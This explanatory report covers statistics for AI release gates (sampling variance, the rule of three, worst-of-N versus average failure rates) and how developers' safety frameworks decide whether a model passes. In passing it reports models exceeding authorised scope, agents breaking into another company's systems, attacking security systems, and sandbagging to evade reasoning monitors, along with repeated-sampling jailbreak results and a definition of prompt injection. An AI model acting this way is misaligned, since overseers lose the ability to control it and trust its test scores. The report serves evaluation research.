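# Statistical release criteria for generative AI models: worst sampled output or typical behaviour

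## What a release gate is and what sampled outputs can measure

A generative AI model, such as a large language model, produces text, code, images or sequences of actions in response to an input. Before releasing a new model, developers usually run it on a set of test inputs, score the results for harm or dangerous ability, and decide whether to go ahead. A release gate is a stated condition that the model must meet in that decision before the developer deploys it, either at all or without further safeguards. Two examples are "fewer than one harmful answer in 10,000" and "no successful break-in to the test network in 50 attempts".

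Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023) described in *Model evaluation for extreme risks* how such tests could inform decisions. The developer uses the results to assess whether the model is safe to deploy and with what guardrails. If the results are worrying, the developer can hold the model back or change the deployment plan. The researchers argued that even a model with good results should be released gradually and tested further after launch, because users find applications that nobody anticipated. Someone still has to choose how many results to collect and which number computed from them to base the decision on.

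In this report, a query is the input given to the model. An output is one sampled response or, for a model that acts through software tools, one complete run. A failure is an output classed as harmful, misaligned or proof of a dangerous capability under a stated scoring rule. The grader is the person, program or model that applies the rule. Graders make mistakes, but the calculations below take their verdicts as correct.

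### Why one query gives many outputs

A language model computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next in a text. Software draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the process until the answer ends. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) formalizes this process. The probability of a complete output is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so any fixed query has a definite probability p of producing a failure. With a vocabulary of V tokens and answers up to L tokens long, there are on the order of V^L possible answers. Computing p exactly is therefore infeasible, and testers have to estimate it from a sample of outputs.

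Even with the randomness switched off, a model often gives different outputs for the same query. A setting called temperature controls how far the draw departs from the most likely token, and at temperature 0 the software always takes that token. In theory, this makes the output repeatable. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces the remaining variation to the servers. A server processes many users' requests together, and the size of the batch changes the order in which the hardware adds numbers. Because of rounding, the sum depends on that order.

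A better reason to leave the temperature alone is that the gate concerns the model users will get. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) advises against lowering the temperature just to reduce noise, because doing so can change what is being measured. In one of the paper's constructed examples, a model's true score on a true/false test is 2/3 at the normal setting and 3/4 at temperature 0.

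The randomness is large enough to affect the results of safety tests. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) examines whether models refuse or comply when someone repeats the same harmful request. It reports a flip rate of 7.8% at temperature 0 and 19.4% at temperature 1. Judging each prompt by a single output misclassified 7.6% of prompts. The paper recommends at least three outputs per prompt for benchmarks and at least ten for deployment decisions.

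Ten outputs will usually reveal a prompt on which the model's behaviour often varies, but they have only about a one in 1,000 chance of catching a failure that occurs once in 10,000 outputs. Such rare failures do occur. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave several small open models 313 plainly harmful requests with no trick wording. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when the researchers took one output for each at temperature 0, and at least one harmful answer to 74.0% when they drew 10,000 outputs for each at temperature 1.

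### Which query arrives and which output comes back

Chance affects a deployed model's behaviour twice, first in which query a user sends and then in which output the model samples in response. The deployment distribution is the mix of queries the model will receive once released. The per-query failure probability, which some papers call the elicitation probability, is the chance that one output sampled for a given query is a failure. Averaging that probability over the deployment distribution gives the average failure rate.

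The two sources of chance respond to different remedies. Suppose a tester draws n queries at random and samples k outputs from each. Write μ for the average failure rate and σ² for the variance of the per-query failure probability from one query to the next. The variance of the tester's estimate of μ is then, in the form that *Beyond the Singular* (2025) gives for benchmark scores:

(μ − μ² − σ²) / (nk) + σ² / n

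The first term comes from random variation in the model's outputs, and the second from random variation in which queries the tester picked. Sampling more outputs per query shrinks the first term towards zero but does not change the second. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) calls the two parts prediction noise and data noise. When Wang compared pairs of models on the same questions, prediction noise was typically larger, so repeated sampling is worthwhile for ordinary benchmarks. In an example of Miller's, where question difficulty is spread evenly from 0 to 1, two answers per question cut the variance by a third compared with one, and four cut it by half, but no number of answers can cut it by more than two-thirds.

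Whether the second term matters depends on what the tester wants to know. NIST's *New Report* of February 2026, a summary of guidance from the US standards institute, distinguishes accuracy on the questions in a benchmark from accuracy across the broader set of similar questions. A tester who cares only about a fixed list of questions can ignore the variation that comes from which questions were chosen, but a developer preparing a public release rarely can, because users will ask questions that aren't on the list.

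A release decision may also turn on whether a failure happens even once. If a query has failure probability p, one output is clean with probability 1 − p, and N independent outputs are all clean with probability (1 − p) multiplied by itself N times. The chance of at least one failure is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^N

If each output has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing, the chance of at least one failure is 1% in 100 outputs, 10% in 1,000 and 63% in 10,000. Ten thousand outputs contain one failure on average, but some batches contain two or three and about 37% contain none. In a footnote, Angell and colleagues confuse this average with the chance of at least one failure. They give a "probability" of 1 for a million daily queries with a failure probability of one in a million, but that is the expected number of failures per day. The chance of at least one is again 63%.

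When the queries differ, the same reasoning applies, but each query has its own probability p. The result is one minus the product of the (1 − p) terms for all the queries, which *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) calls the aggregate risk.

### Two models with the same average

Two imaginary models fail in different ways. Model A has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing on any given query. Model B always fails on one query in 10,000 and never fails on the rest.

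If a tester draws queries at random and takes one output from each, the results can't be used to tell Model A from Model B. Both models have the same probability of every possible failure count, because each fresh query has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failure either way. The variance formula also gives the same total for both when k is 1, although all of the variance comes from the first term for Model A and from the second term for Model B.

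Suppose the tester now samples one query 10,000 times. Model A will probably fail once or twice, while Model B will either fail every time or, far more likely, never fail. A run with no failures would not show which model is being tested, because Model A also has a 37% chance of producing one, so the tester might repeat the test on ten queries. The chance of seeing no failures across all ten is about 1 in 22,000 for Model A and 99.9% for Model B.

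| Statistic | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Average failure rate | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Expected failures in one million ordinary queries | 100 | 100 |
| Share of queries with at least one failure in 10,000 outputs | 63% | 0.01% |
| Highest per-query failure probability | 1 in 10,000 | 1 |

The third row is an example of the success rate at N attempts, the share of test cases in which at least one of N outputs is a failure. Model A looks thousands of times worse by this measure, and Model B looks thousands of times worse by the measure in the fourth row, although ordinary users encounter failures equally often with either model. Jones and colleagues call the fourth-row measure the worst-query risk when they compute it over a set of sampled queries.

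Which model is more dangerous depends on who is using it. A malicious user of Model A can get a failure by repeating any query about 10,000 times. A malicious user of Model B has to find a query that fails, but can then reproduce the failure on demand and share the query with others. Real models lie between these extremes, and their failure probabilities vary widely across queries, so a developer cannot infer one row of the table from another.

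### What a clean test rules out

Suppose the tester draws n queries at random, samples one output for each, and the grader finds no failures. The average failure rate may still be above zero.

Surgeons faced this question before AI developers did. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) looked at published series of keyhole operations in which no patient had lost a limb or died from a major vascular injury. They calculated the highest risk that would still give n clean operations in a row 5% of the time by solving (1 − risk)^n = 0.05. For n above about 30, this risk is very nearly 3/n, a result known as the rule of three, which they took from a 1983 paper by the statistician Hanley. The clean records they examined were compatible with injury rates from 4 in 1,000 up to 12 in 100.

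The figure 3/n is a 95% upper confidence bound, the highest failure rate still compatible with the test result at that confidence level. A test of 1,000 outputs with no failures gives a bound of 0.3%. A model whose true failure rate is 1 in 10,000 would pass that test 90% of the time. Lowering the bound to 1 in 10,000 requires about 30,000 outputs with no failures.

The exact version is the Clopper-Pearson interval, which also handles tests that find failures. With one failure in a large sample, the upper bound rises from about 3/n to about 4.7/n. For the zero-failure case, *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* (2026), a paper on detecting machine-written text, calculates that a bound below 0.1% requires 2,995 clean trials, compared with 3,000 by the rule of three. Some authors quote a two-sided interval, which splits the 5% between a lower and an upper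 limit and so gives a higher upper bound at the same nominal 95%. The formula used by Nazeri and colleagues, for example, gives about 3.7/n for a clean test, rather than 3/n.

Over many such tests, the bound would be at or above the true rate at least 95% of the time. This does not imply a 95% probability that the true rate of the particular model being tested is below its bound. The guarantee no longer holds if the tester keeps sampling until the result looks good, because the calculation assumes a sample size fixed in advance.

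Independence is the assumption most likely to fail in practice. Suppose a test samples 100 outputs for each of 100 queries and all are clean. If the model resembles Model B, the 100 outputs from each query amount to a single observation, so the test supports a bound of only about 3% on the average failure rate, not the 0.03% that the rule gives for n = 10,000. Queries that share an origin, such as variations on one template, cause a milder form of the same problem. Miller measured the effect on a reading-comprehension benchmark with many questions per passage, where accounting for the grouping tripled the standard error. The queries must also come from the deployment distribution, because a clean record on questions that users never ask puts no bound on the failure rate for the ones they do.

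### Gates on capability and gates on behaviour

The measures so far count failures, which is irrelevant for some gates. Shevlane and colleagues distinguished dangerous-capability evaluations, which test what harm a model is able to cause, from alignment evaluations, which test whether it has the propensity to cause it. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) defines the terms more precisely. A model has a capability if it would usually succeed at the task when it tried, and it can have the capability without the propensity. The paper's example is a model that knows how to instruct someone in making a bioweapon but refrains.

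That model would fail a capability gate and might well pass a behaviour gate. A capability gate tests whether the model can do the thing. The capability thresholds in developers' safety frameworks (levels of dangerous ability that call for stronger safeguards) are of this kind. The mix of ordinary queries hardly matters here, and one verified success may be enough to decide the result. Failing to find a success is much weaker evidence because, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), the worst behaviour a test finds is typically only a lower bound on the worst possible. A behaviour gate measures how often the model does the thing, so the mix of queries matters a great deal. Developers may want both. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), on a coding model, treats capabilities and propensities separately and offers one propensity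 test as a first step, which checks whether the model's outputs contradict what it has learned.

The distinction is less clear when success is possible but rare. A model that writes a working cyberattack once in 10,000 tries would not "usually succeed", so by the definition above it lacks the capability. Yet an attacker can run every attempt and keep the one that works. Instructions for a toxin are not as easy to test, so the attacker would struggle to find the correct recipe among 9,999 wrong ones. A capability gate therefore needs a stated number of attempts and an assumption about who will sort through them.

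People who accept this arithmetic still disagree about which number to base the release decision on. Some would use a worst-of-N criterion, which judges the model by the most harmful or most capable of N sampled outputs, because a single severe failure can be intolerable and a determined user can keep asking. Others would use the average failure rate over the queries that users actually send, because it determines how often the model will fail in ordinary use. Jones and colleagues' work supports basing the decision on a forecast that extrapolates from a test of hundreds or thousands of queries to the billions that may follow release. The most sceptical view is that no sample of feasible size can show that a model is free of rare, severe harms. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) partly supports this view, judging current tests "not yet sufficient to rule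 out a given harmful capability or behaviour".

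## How AI developers' safety frameworks decide whether a model passes

In a frontier safety framework, an AI developer sets out how it will test its most capable models for catastrophic risks and what it will do about the results. Anthropic published the first in September 2023. Eleven other companies have since adopted similar documents, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, in which GovAI, an AI governance research centre, assesses Anthropic's 2026 rewrite of its framework.

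The safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind describe dangerous abilities in words and leave people inside the company to judge from its tests whether a model has them. None of the three sets a worst-of-N criterion or a maximum failure rate, though a framework would be the natural place to do so.

### What triggers a decision

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the current version, took effect on 8 July 2026. Two of its four capability thresholds concern chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses the lower one if it can significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use weapons capable of catastrophic damage. It crosses the higher one if it can replace the few world-leading specialists whom a well-funded team would otherwise need to develop a novel weapon. The third threshold covers AI systems that could sabotage the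 organisations relying on them, for instance by manipulating evidence about their own safety. The fourth covers models that can automate or dramatically accelerate the work of top research teams, though for now Anthropic applies it only to AI research.

Anthropic will consider its threshold for AI research met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. It will also consider the threshold met if AI capabilities start to advance at double the earlier rate, automation plausibly accounts for much of the doubling, and the trend points to further acceleration. Testers cannot measure either number from a sample of outputs, because the first depends on a company's payroll and the second on the pace of the whole field.

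Anthropic asks for a "strong argument" that the model will not make catastrophic harm significantly more likely. Its policy doesn't fix any test, sample size, confidence level or number of attempts, and the company writes that it cannot yet specify in detail which evaluations will determine whether a model has passed a threshold. Staff present the evidence in a Risk Report every three to six months, and publish a separate analysis if the company releases a significantly more capable model in between. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether to go ahead.

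Crossing a threshold does not in itself block a release. Since version 3.0 of its framework, from February 2026, Anthropic has separated its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and the demand for a strong argument is one of the recommendations. The company commits to delaying development and deployment of models that meet its threshold for automated AI research if it either has a clear lead over its competitors or has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can show they have contained the risk. It would also strongly consider a pause in other cases. In earlier versions, Anthropic committed not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. GovAI considers it better, on balance, for a company to be honest about constraints than to keep commitments it won't follow in practice. That may be right, but the change leaves Anthropic with fewer release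 gates in the strict sense.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is closer to a conventional release gate. It tracks three kinds of ability (biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement) and defines two levels for each, High and Critical. A High model significantly increases existing risks of severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A Critical model introduces unprecedented ways to cause such harm. OpenAI may not deploy a High model until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and a Critical model needs such safeguards even during development.

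Before deployment, OpenAI runs automated tests called scalable evaluations on every model that its framework covers. Each test has an "indicative threshold", a score set in advance that suggests the model may have reached a capability level. The framework doesn't include those scores or the number of outputs or attempts behind them. The scores alone don't determine the result. The Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders, considers them with all the other evidence and applies "holistic judgment". It can conclude that the model has reached the capability level, conclude that it hasn't, or ask for a "deep dive", such as testing by human experts or a laboratory study. The group makes recommendations, but the chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final decision. A committee of the board can review that decision, and the board can reverse it.

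OpenAI also undertakes to choose, for each safeguard, a measure of how well it works and a threshold it must reach. The framework suggests measures such as the effort testers need to break through a safeguard and the share of harmful behaviour a monitor catches, but it sets no required value for either. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 text, approves of the general direction of the safeguards against misuse but finds it "very unclear what level of assurance would suffice".

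The 2025 versions of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* call their thresholds critical capability levels. The company runs early-warning evaluations and gives each an alert threshold, which a model should reach before it reaches the critical level. If a model reaches a critical level, the company reviews a safety case (a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable) before general release. As at OpenAI, a preset score triggers closer review, but people decide whether to release the model. The framework does not set a common sample size or confidence level for the tests.

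### Why the companies prefer judgement

Anthropic's first policy called for prespecified evaluations. The October 2024 version replaced them with a general duty to argue that a model is "sufficiently far" from a threshold. Anthropic explained in the changelog that fixed tests may miss new risks or trigger far below the level of concern. It also said its most accurate tests changed so often that it had become impractical for the board to approve them in advance.

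Developers have some reason not to commit to a fixed test. A test written in January may be too easy by June, and answers to a published test can end up in a model's training data. A developer bound to the old test would then have to act on a score it no longer trusted.

The drawback is that nobody outside the company can tell whether a model met the standard or the company changed the standard. Section 1's confidence bounds hold only if the tester sets the sample size before looking at the results. The same problem arises on a larger scale when executives decide what counts as sufficient evidence after seeing how the model did, while a launch depends on their decision. Anthropic acknowledges part of this problem in its policy, which says that one developer's idea of good risk assessment "may be very different from another's". It hopes that outside bodies will eventually judge the arguments.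 For now, it requires an external review of a Risk Report only when the report covers models past the AI-research threshold and redactions prevent outsiders from judging it, or when the trust that helps oversee the company asks for one.

The wording of the thresholds also changes. Anthropic revised its policy four times between April and July 2026, and three of those revisions changed the definition of a threshold. The July revision specified that the threshold is not met if AI tools greatly speed up research but other factors slow it down, so that overall progress stays constant. Anthropic acknowledged that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

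The required safeguards can also depend on what competitors have released, so the same model with the same test results could pass in one year and fail in another. If another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable protections, OpenAI may relax its own requirements, provided it announces the change, stays more protective than the other developer, and does not meaningfully increase the overall risk. Anthropic can likewise argue that its models add little to the risk that other companies' models already pose, but its board and its oversight trust must then approve the Risk Report.

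### Ruling out a threshold

A capability test can show that a model has a dangerous ability, give the developer good grounds for believing that the model lacks it, or leave the developer unsure. The phrase "cannot rule out" refers to the third case. An inconclusive test leads to stronger safeguards if the developer acts whenever it cannot rule out that the model has reached a threshold, but allows the developer to proceed if it waits for proof of the ability.

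Ruling something out in this sense is much harder than obtaining a small upper confidence bound. If a model fails 3,000 independent attempts at a laboratory-planning task, the upper bound on its success rate at that task, with that set-up, is about 0.1%. But the threshold concerns whether the model could significantly help a real person make a weapon. The task is only a proxy for that, and a real attacker might use better tools or prompts. OpenAI's framework therefore treats any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what a model can do.

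Developers often begin by testing a model on tasks much easier than the dangerous ones they are concerned about. A model that cannot troubleshoot a routine laboratory procedure is unlikely to be able to guide a novice through making a pathogen. Passing such a test is only weak evidence that the model is dangerous, because making a pathogen involves many more steps. As models improve, they pass all the easy tests, and developers have to rely on expert opinion or expensive studies.

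In February 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the AI-research threshold then in force, according to its log of policy updates (Anthropic, 2026). It added that "confidently ruling out this threshold is becoming increasingly difficult" and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". Anthropic chose not to rely on these assessments alone and also published a report on the model's sabotage risk, as it had already committed to do for every frontier model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5. Such a report was some of the work that a model above the threshold would have required.

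In the system card published with Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026, Anthropic judged that the model had reached the lower of the two weapons thresholds (CB-1) but not the higher (CB-2). Under the policy, a model past CB-1 needs filters at least as robust as the company's original ones, access controls, and continuing efforts to find ways around them. For a model past CB-2, Anthropic would extend protections of at least that strength to more kinds of use.

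Counting a model's harmful answers could not distinguish the two thresholds. To define the higher one, Anthropic imagines a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading programmes. It asks whether the model could replace a specialist of whom only hundreds exist, on a project that could do as much harm as COVID-19 or more. Nobody can run that experiment, so a developer has to infer the answer from partial tests and experts' opinions of the model's work.

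### The safety buffer

Developers test their models only periodically, and the models improve between tests. If the test threshold is met only when a model already has a dangerous ability, the developer may not discover it until after release. A safety buffer is meant to prevent this by setting the threshold below the level of concern.

Anthropic's first policy expressed the buffer in terms of effective compute, which is the computing power used in training multiplied by the efficiency of the training methods. The policy called for a sixfold buffer, so that the tests would trigger a warning while a model still needed six times as much effective compute to reach the threshold. If the developer tested again after every fourfold increase, a model just below the trigger at one test would, by the next test, have about two-thirds of the effective compute needed to reach the threshold, which would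 leave the developer time to prepare.

The calculation works only if the developer can predict how a dangerous ability will grow with effective compute. In a review of its first year under the policy, Anthropic reported that its techniques could not predict this confidently, and that it had not explicitly designed its evaluations in one domain to establish the sixfold buffer. It relied instead on observation and rough forecasts. It also admitted that some evaluations had lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as best-of-N, in which the tester keeps the best of several attempts. Anthropic considered the resulting risk minimal. However, if a test counts only the first attempt, the buffer can be smaller than the developer believes, because a user who tries many times can get better results than the test measured.

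The October 2024 version dropped the sixfold figure and a rule that testers should devote 1% of computing power to elicitation. It called for informal estimates of how further scaling and research would change a model's performance. Anthropic said it aspired to a precise buffer, but that the science of evaluation was not mature enough to support one.

OpenAI's framework has buffers without a fixed size. Work on safeguards begins when a model "appears likely" to cross a threshold, before any formal finding that it has. Models that OpenAI forecasts will reach the Critical level need extra protection during development. The framework also covers sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test. If testers cannot overcome it, they are to use a conservative upper bound on what the model would otherwise have scored, but the framework gives no formula for that bound.

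### How OpenAI classified GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI first applied these rules to a model near its highest level, Critical, in August 2026. A model is Critical for cybersecurity if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws (zero-days) of all severity levels in many well-defended, critical real-world systems without human intervention. It is also Critical if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal.

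On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, a model it had not yet released. It had concluded this the night before, based on a few days of internal evaluations and expert assessments. It paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements, and began monitoring all uses of the model as an agent, including in training. Doubt was enough to trigger these measures, as the framework intends for models that may be approaching Critical.

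On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) stated as a finding what had previously been in doubt. The evidence for that finding shows how much a capability gate depends on a few striking successes. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of writing attacks for known flaws. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen some of that material in training, so it built a new test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Astra did far better on this test than the company's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two zero-days. In sessions led by experts, Astra built an attack that took over a computer when the browser opened a web page file. It also combined several flaws in a hardened operating system to give an ordinary user account full control.

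One working attack of this kind is strong evidence however many attempts Astra needed, and OpenAI's announcement doesn't give that number for the expert-led attacks. But the first condition requires zero-days of all severity levels in "many" critical systems, and the announcement describes a browser, an operating system and a set of V8 flaws. OpenAI had to judge whether those amounted to "many". It weighed the evidence "all together" and chose the more cautious answer.

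The framework of April 2025 had a capability threshold for Critical models but no safeguard standard for them. OpenAI had to halt further development until it had specified one, and it expected to update the text before any model reached the threshold. On 18 August the company was still rewriting the framework, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), although it already had preliminary evidence that Astra might be Critical. The headline refers to a July incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into another AI company's systems during a test. After that incident OpenAI paused some training, including some for Astra, for two weeks, then continued smaller-scale work under tighter controls. It restarted a large training run for future versions on 28 August, once new security requirements were in place. Its announcement of 1 September said that safeguards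 for a Critical model must cover both misuse by people and unauthorised action by the model itself.

In the same announcement, OpenAI concluded that Astra's safeguards sufficiently minimised the risk. It reported that the model refused 91.5% of requests in tests that try to trick it into giving forbidden cyber assistance, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI did not say what percentage would have been too low. The average also does not show whether each trick works 8.5% of the time or 8.5% of the tricks always work, the same difference as between Model A and Model B in section 1. OpenAI also uses filters and monitoring behind the model, so a request that the model accepts may still fail.

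As one test of Astra's own conduct, OpenAI gave it extremely hard hacking tasks and watched whether it would take a forbidden shortcut by attacking the surrounding security systems instead of solving the tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, tried to reach those systems in 56% of tests, and Astra did so in none. The announcement doesn't include the number of tests. By the rule of three, the upper bound on Astra's rate in this setting would be about 3% after 100 independent tests and 0.3% after 1,000. Either would be a large improvement over the older model, but a release criterion would need to specify how low the bound must be.

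When Astra came out on 3 September, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) mentioned an alignment evaluation that a model must pass before employees may use it. This is a full behaviour gate, although the summary gives no pass mark. The company also compared Astra with its predecessor in a simulation built from its own employees' tasks. When testers pushed Astra to evade the monitors that read its reasoning, it could do badly on evaluations on purpose (sandbagging) without detection. OpenAI noted that this evidence came largely from tests in which it had told the model to evade monitoring. Even so, the finding makes it harder to conclude from a low score that a model lacks an ability.

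OpenAI restricts access to models it rates Critical but can still release them. It initially limited Astra's advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers. In November it gave the same rating to GPT-6 Cyber, a model built to find and exploit security flaws, and released it to vetted customers, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*.

### How OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra

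OpenAI had planned to release its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, publicly in October 2026 but shelved the release in September. Reuters, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), relayed the finding that the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope, meaning that it did things without permission. The release was shelved because of the model's behaviour, whereas Astra's Critical rating had concerned its abilities.

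OpenAI has since confirmed the decision in general terms. *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) cites GPT-6.1 Astra as an example of OpenAI holding back a model when more time is needed to meet its safety standards. The company now requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before external release. At each stage, it asks whether the combined protections are enough for what the model can do and what it can reach.

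The public therefore knows what kind of behaviour was at fault and that OpenAI considered it serious enough to delay a product. The failure rate, the number of test runs and the failure rate OpenAI would have accepted do not appear to be public. The 2025 framework is little help, because it refers to a model that "consistently" follows instructions and shows "sufficiently minimal" signs of misaligned behaviour. An agent that stays within its permissions in 99% of tasks and one that does so in 99.99% might both count as consistent, although over a million tasks the first would exceed its permissions 10,000 times and the second 100 times.

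OpenAI has also proposed rules for the whole industry. According to RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати*, it wants developers to demonstrate adequate safeguards before crossing each new capability threshold. It suggests setting the thresholds partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, and making the first condition that people can monitor the model's behaviour well enough. Companies could at least agree in advance on the perplexity values at which a developer has to produce evidence, but they would still need to define how much monitoring is enough.

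### What outside rules require

Both companies address their legal obligations in separate documents. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, for instance, covers its duties under Californian law and the European Union's AI Act. For developers of the most capable models, the main EU text is the safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* (2025), which companies can sign to help show that they comply with the Act.

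The Code calls for more rigour than companies commit to in their own frameworks. Signatories define measurable tiers of risk, explain which they consider acceptable, and add a safety margin for uncertainty, including whether testers failed to draw out everything a model can do. Their evaluations must have internal validity (the results are true of the test setting) and external validity (the results hold outside it), and other evaluators should be able to reproduce them. Developers choose the sample size, confidence level and acceptable failure rate, so two signatories could comply with the Code while using very different standards of proof.

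NIST's guidance of February 2026 is more technical and is voluntary. It distinguishes accuracy on a fixed benchmark from accuracy across similar questions. Testing a model against an indicative threshold on a fixed set of tasks measures only the first. A developer that follows the guidance has to decide which of the two its threshold refers to and estimate the uncertainty accordingly. The guidance sets no maximum failure rate for release.

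SaferAI, an AI risk management non-profit, has graded the frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria for how well they provide for identifying, analysing, treating and governing risks. The overall scores run from 8% to 34%. They cover only written commitments, which may not match what a company does in practice. The graded versions date from 2025 or earlier, before Anthropic's rewrite of February 2026. One of the most common gaps SaferAI found was the lack of a quantitative risk tolerance, a stated limit on how likely a harm of a given size may be. Without such a limit, a developer has nothing to compare a measured failure rate with.

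## The case for judging a model by the worst output found

A developer that wants a firm limit could apply it to the worst of N sampled outputs. The argument for this worst-of-N criterion starts from the fact that malicious users use a model differently from most users.

### Retries, severity and irreversible release

Someone who wants forbidden help can ask again after every refusal, discard the useless answers and keep the best one. If a model gives a usable answer once in 1,000 attempts, its average failure rate looks excellent, yet a person who repeats the request 3,000 times has a 95% chance of getting one. The average doesn't describe this person's results because their requests are not randomly chosen. The argument assumes that the user can tell which answer works, so it applies better to the cyberattack in section 1 than to the toxin recipe.

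A separate argument for judging a model by its worst output is that an average failure rate ignores severity. One model might give 1,000 insulting replies in a million requests, while another gives a single working plan for spreading a dangerous pathogen in the same number. By average failure rate, the second model looks 1,000 times safer. A developer could correct for this by weighting each failure by the harm it would do, but would then have to estimate the harm of a pandemic. A worst-case limit avoids that calculation, since one output of this kind is enough to fail the model.

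Some releases are also impossible to undo. When users discover a dangerous failure in a model that runs only on its developer's servers, the developer can add filters, close accounts or withdraw the model. It loses these options once it publishes the model's weights (the numbers that define it, which anyone can then copy and run). Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) acknowledge this lack of meaningful remedies in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, a study from OpenAI. They also criticize the usual practice of reporting how often an open model refuses unsafe prompts, because it tests the released version and a determined attacker can modify the model first.

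These arguments are strongest for deliberate misuse and for harms so large that even one occurrence is unacceptable. They are weaker for a model that occasionally gives poor medical advice, because the total damage depends on how many people receive that advice.

### What 10,000 outputs per request revealed

The Llama-3.1-8B result in section 1 comes from an experiment on five small open models, all safety-trained. Angell and colleagues took their 313 harmful requests from StrongREJECT, a public benchmark. One is for help with an email that would deceive people into revealing their banking details. For each model, the table compares the single output at temperature 0 with the 10,000 outputs at temperature 1.

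| Model | Requests with a harmful answer, one output | Requests with at least one harmful answer, 10,000 outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

For Olmo-3-7B, the safest of the five on both measures, the number of requests with a harmful answer rose from one to 56. The change in temperature could explain part of the increase, but the share of requests with a harmful answer also rose steadily as the researchers drew more outputs at temperature 1.

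The number of outputs also affected which model looked safer. With fewer than about 1,000 outputs per request, Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B did, but with more outputs it gave them to more requests. Phi-4 and Qwen2.5-7B had similar failure rates with one output per request, at 1.0% and 1.6%, but after 10,000 outputs Qwen2.5-7B had failed on more than twice as many requests, a difference that a developer choosing between them would largely miss by sampling only once.

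Such a large sample requires a very accurate grader. In this experiment the grader was a language model that scored each answer from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25, and the researchers counted scores of 0.75 and above as harmful. If it wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, a perfectly safe model would appear to fail on 63% of the requests. The paper acknowledges that such graders make mistakes, but Olmo-3-7B's result suggests that these errors don't explain most of the effect. If false alarms were equally common for all five models, they could account for at most 17.9% of requests, far short of the 74.0% for Llama-3.1-8B. A developer using a worst-of-N gate can also have people check the flagged outputs, which will be few if the model is nearly safe.

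The experiment supports the argument from retries better than the argument from severity, because many of the benchmark's requests concern fraud, harassment or prejudice, where a single harmful answer is not catastrophic. The models tested are small and answer without a separate reasoning stage, so the percentages are weak evidence about the largest commercial systems.

Paraphrasing a request can produce a failure in fewer attempts than repeating it word for word. Angell and colleagues had another model paraphrase requests without trying to make them more persuasive. For one request, they estimated that Llama-3.1-8B's failure probability was about 1 in 8 million with the original wording and 28% with the worst of 25 paraphrases. (Section 5 covers their method of estimating such small probabilities.) A test of 10,000 outputs from the original wording would almost certainly have found no failures.

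### Success rates by number of attempts

Anthropic reports some prompt injection results by number of attempts. In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in a web page, email or file so that an AI agent reading it acts against its user's wishes. The attacker can try repeatedly and may need to succeed only once.

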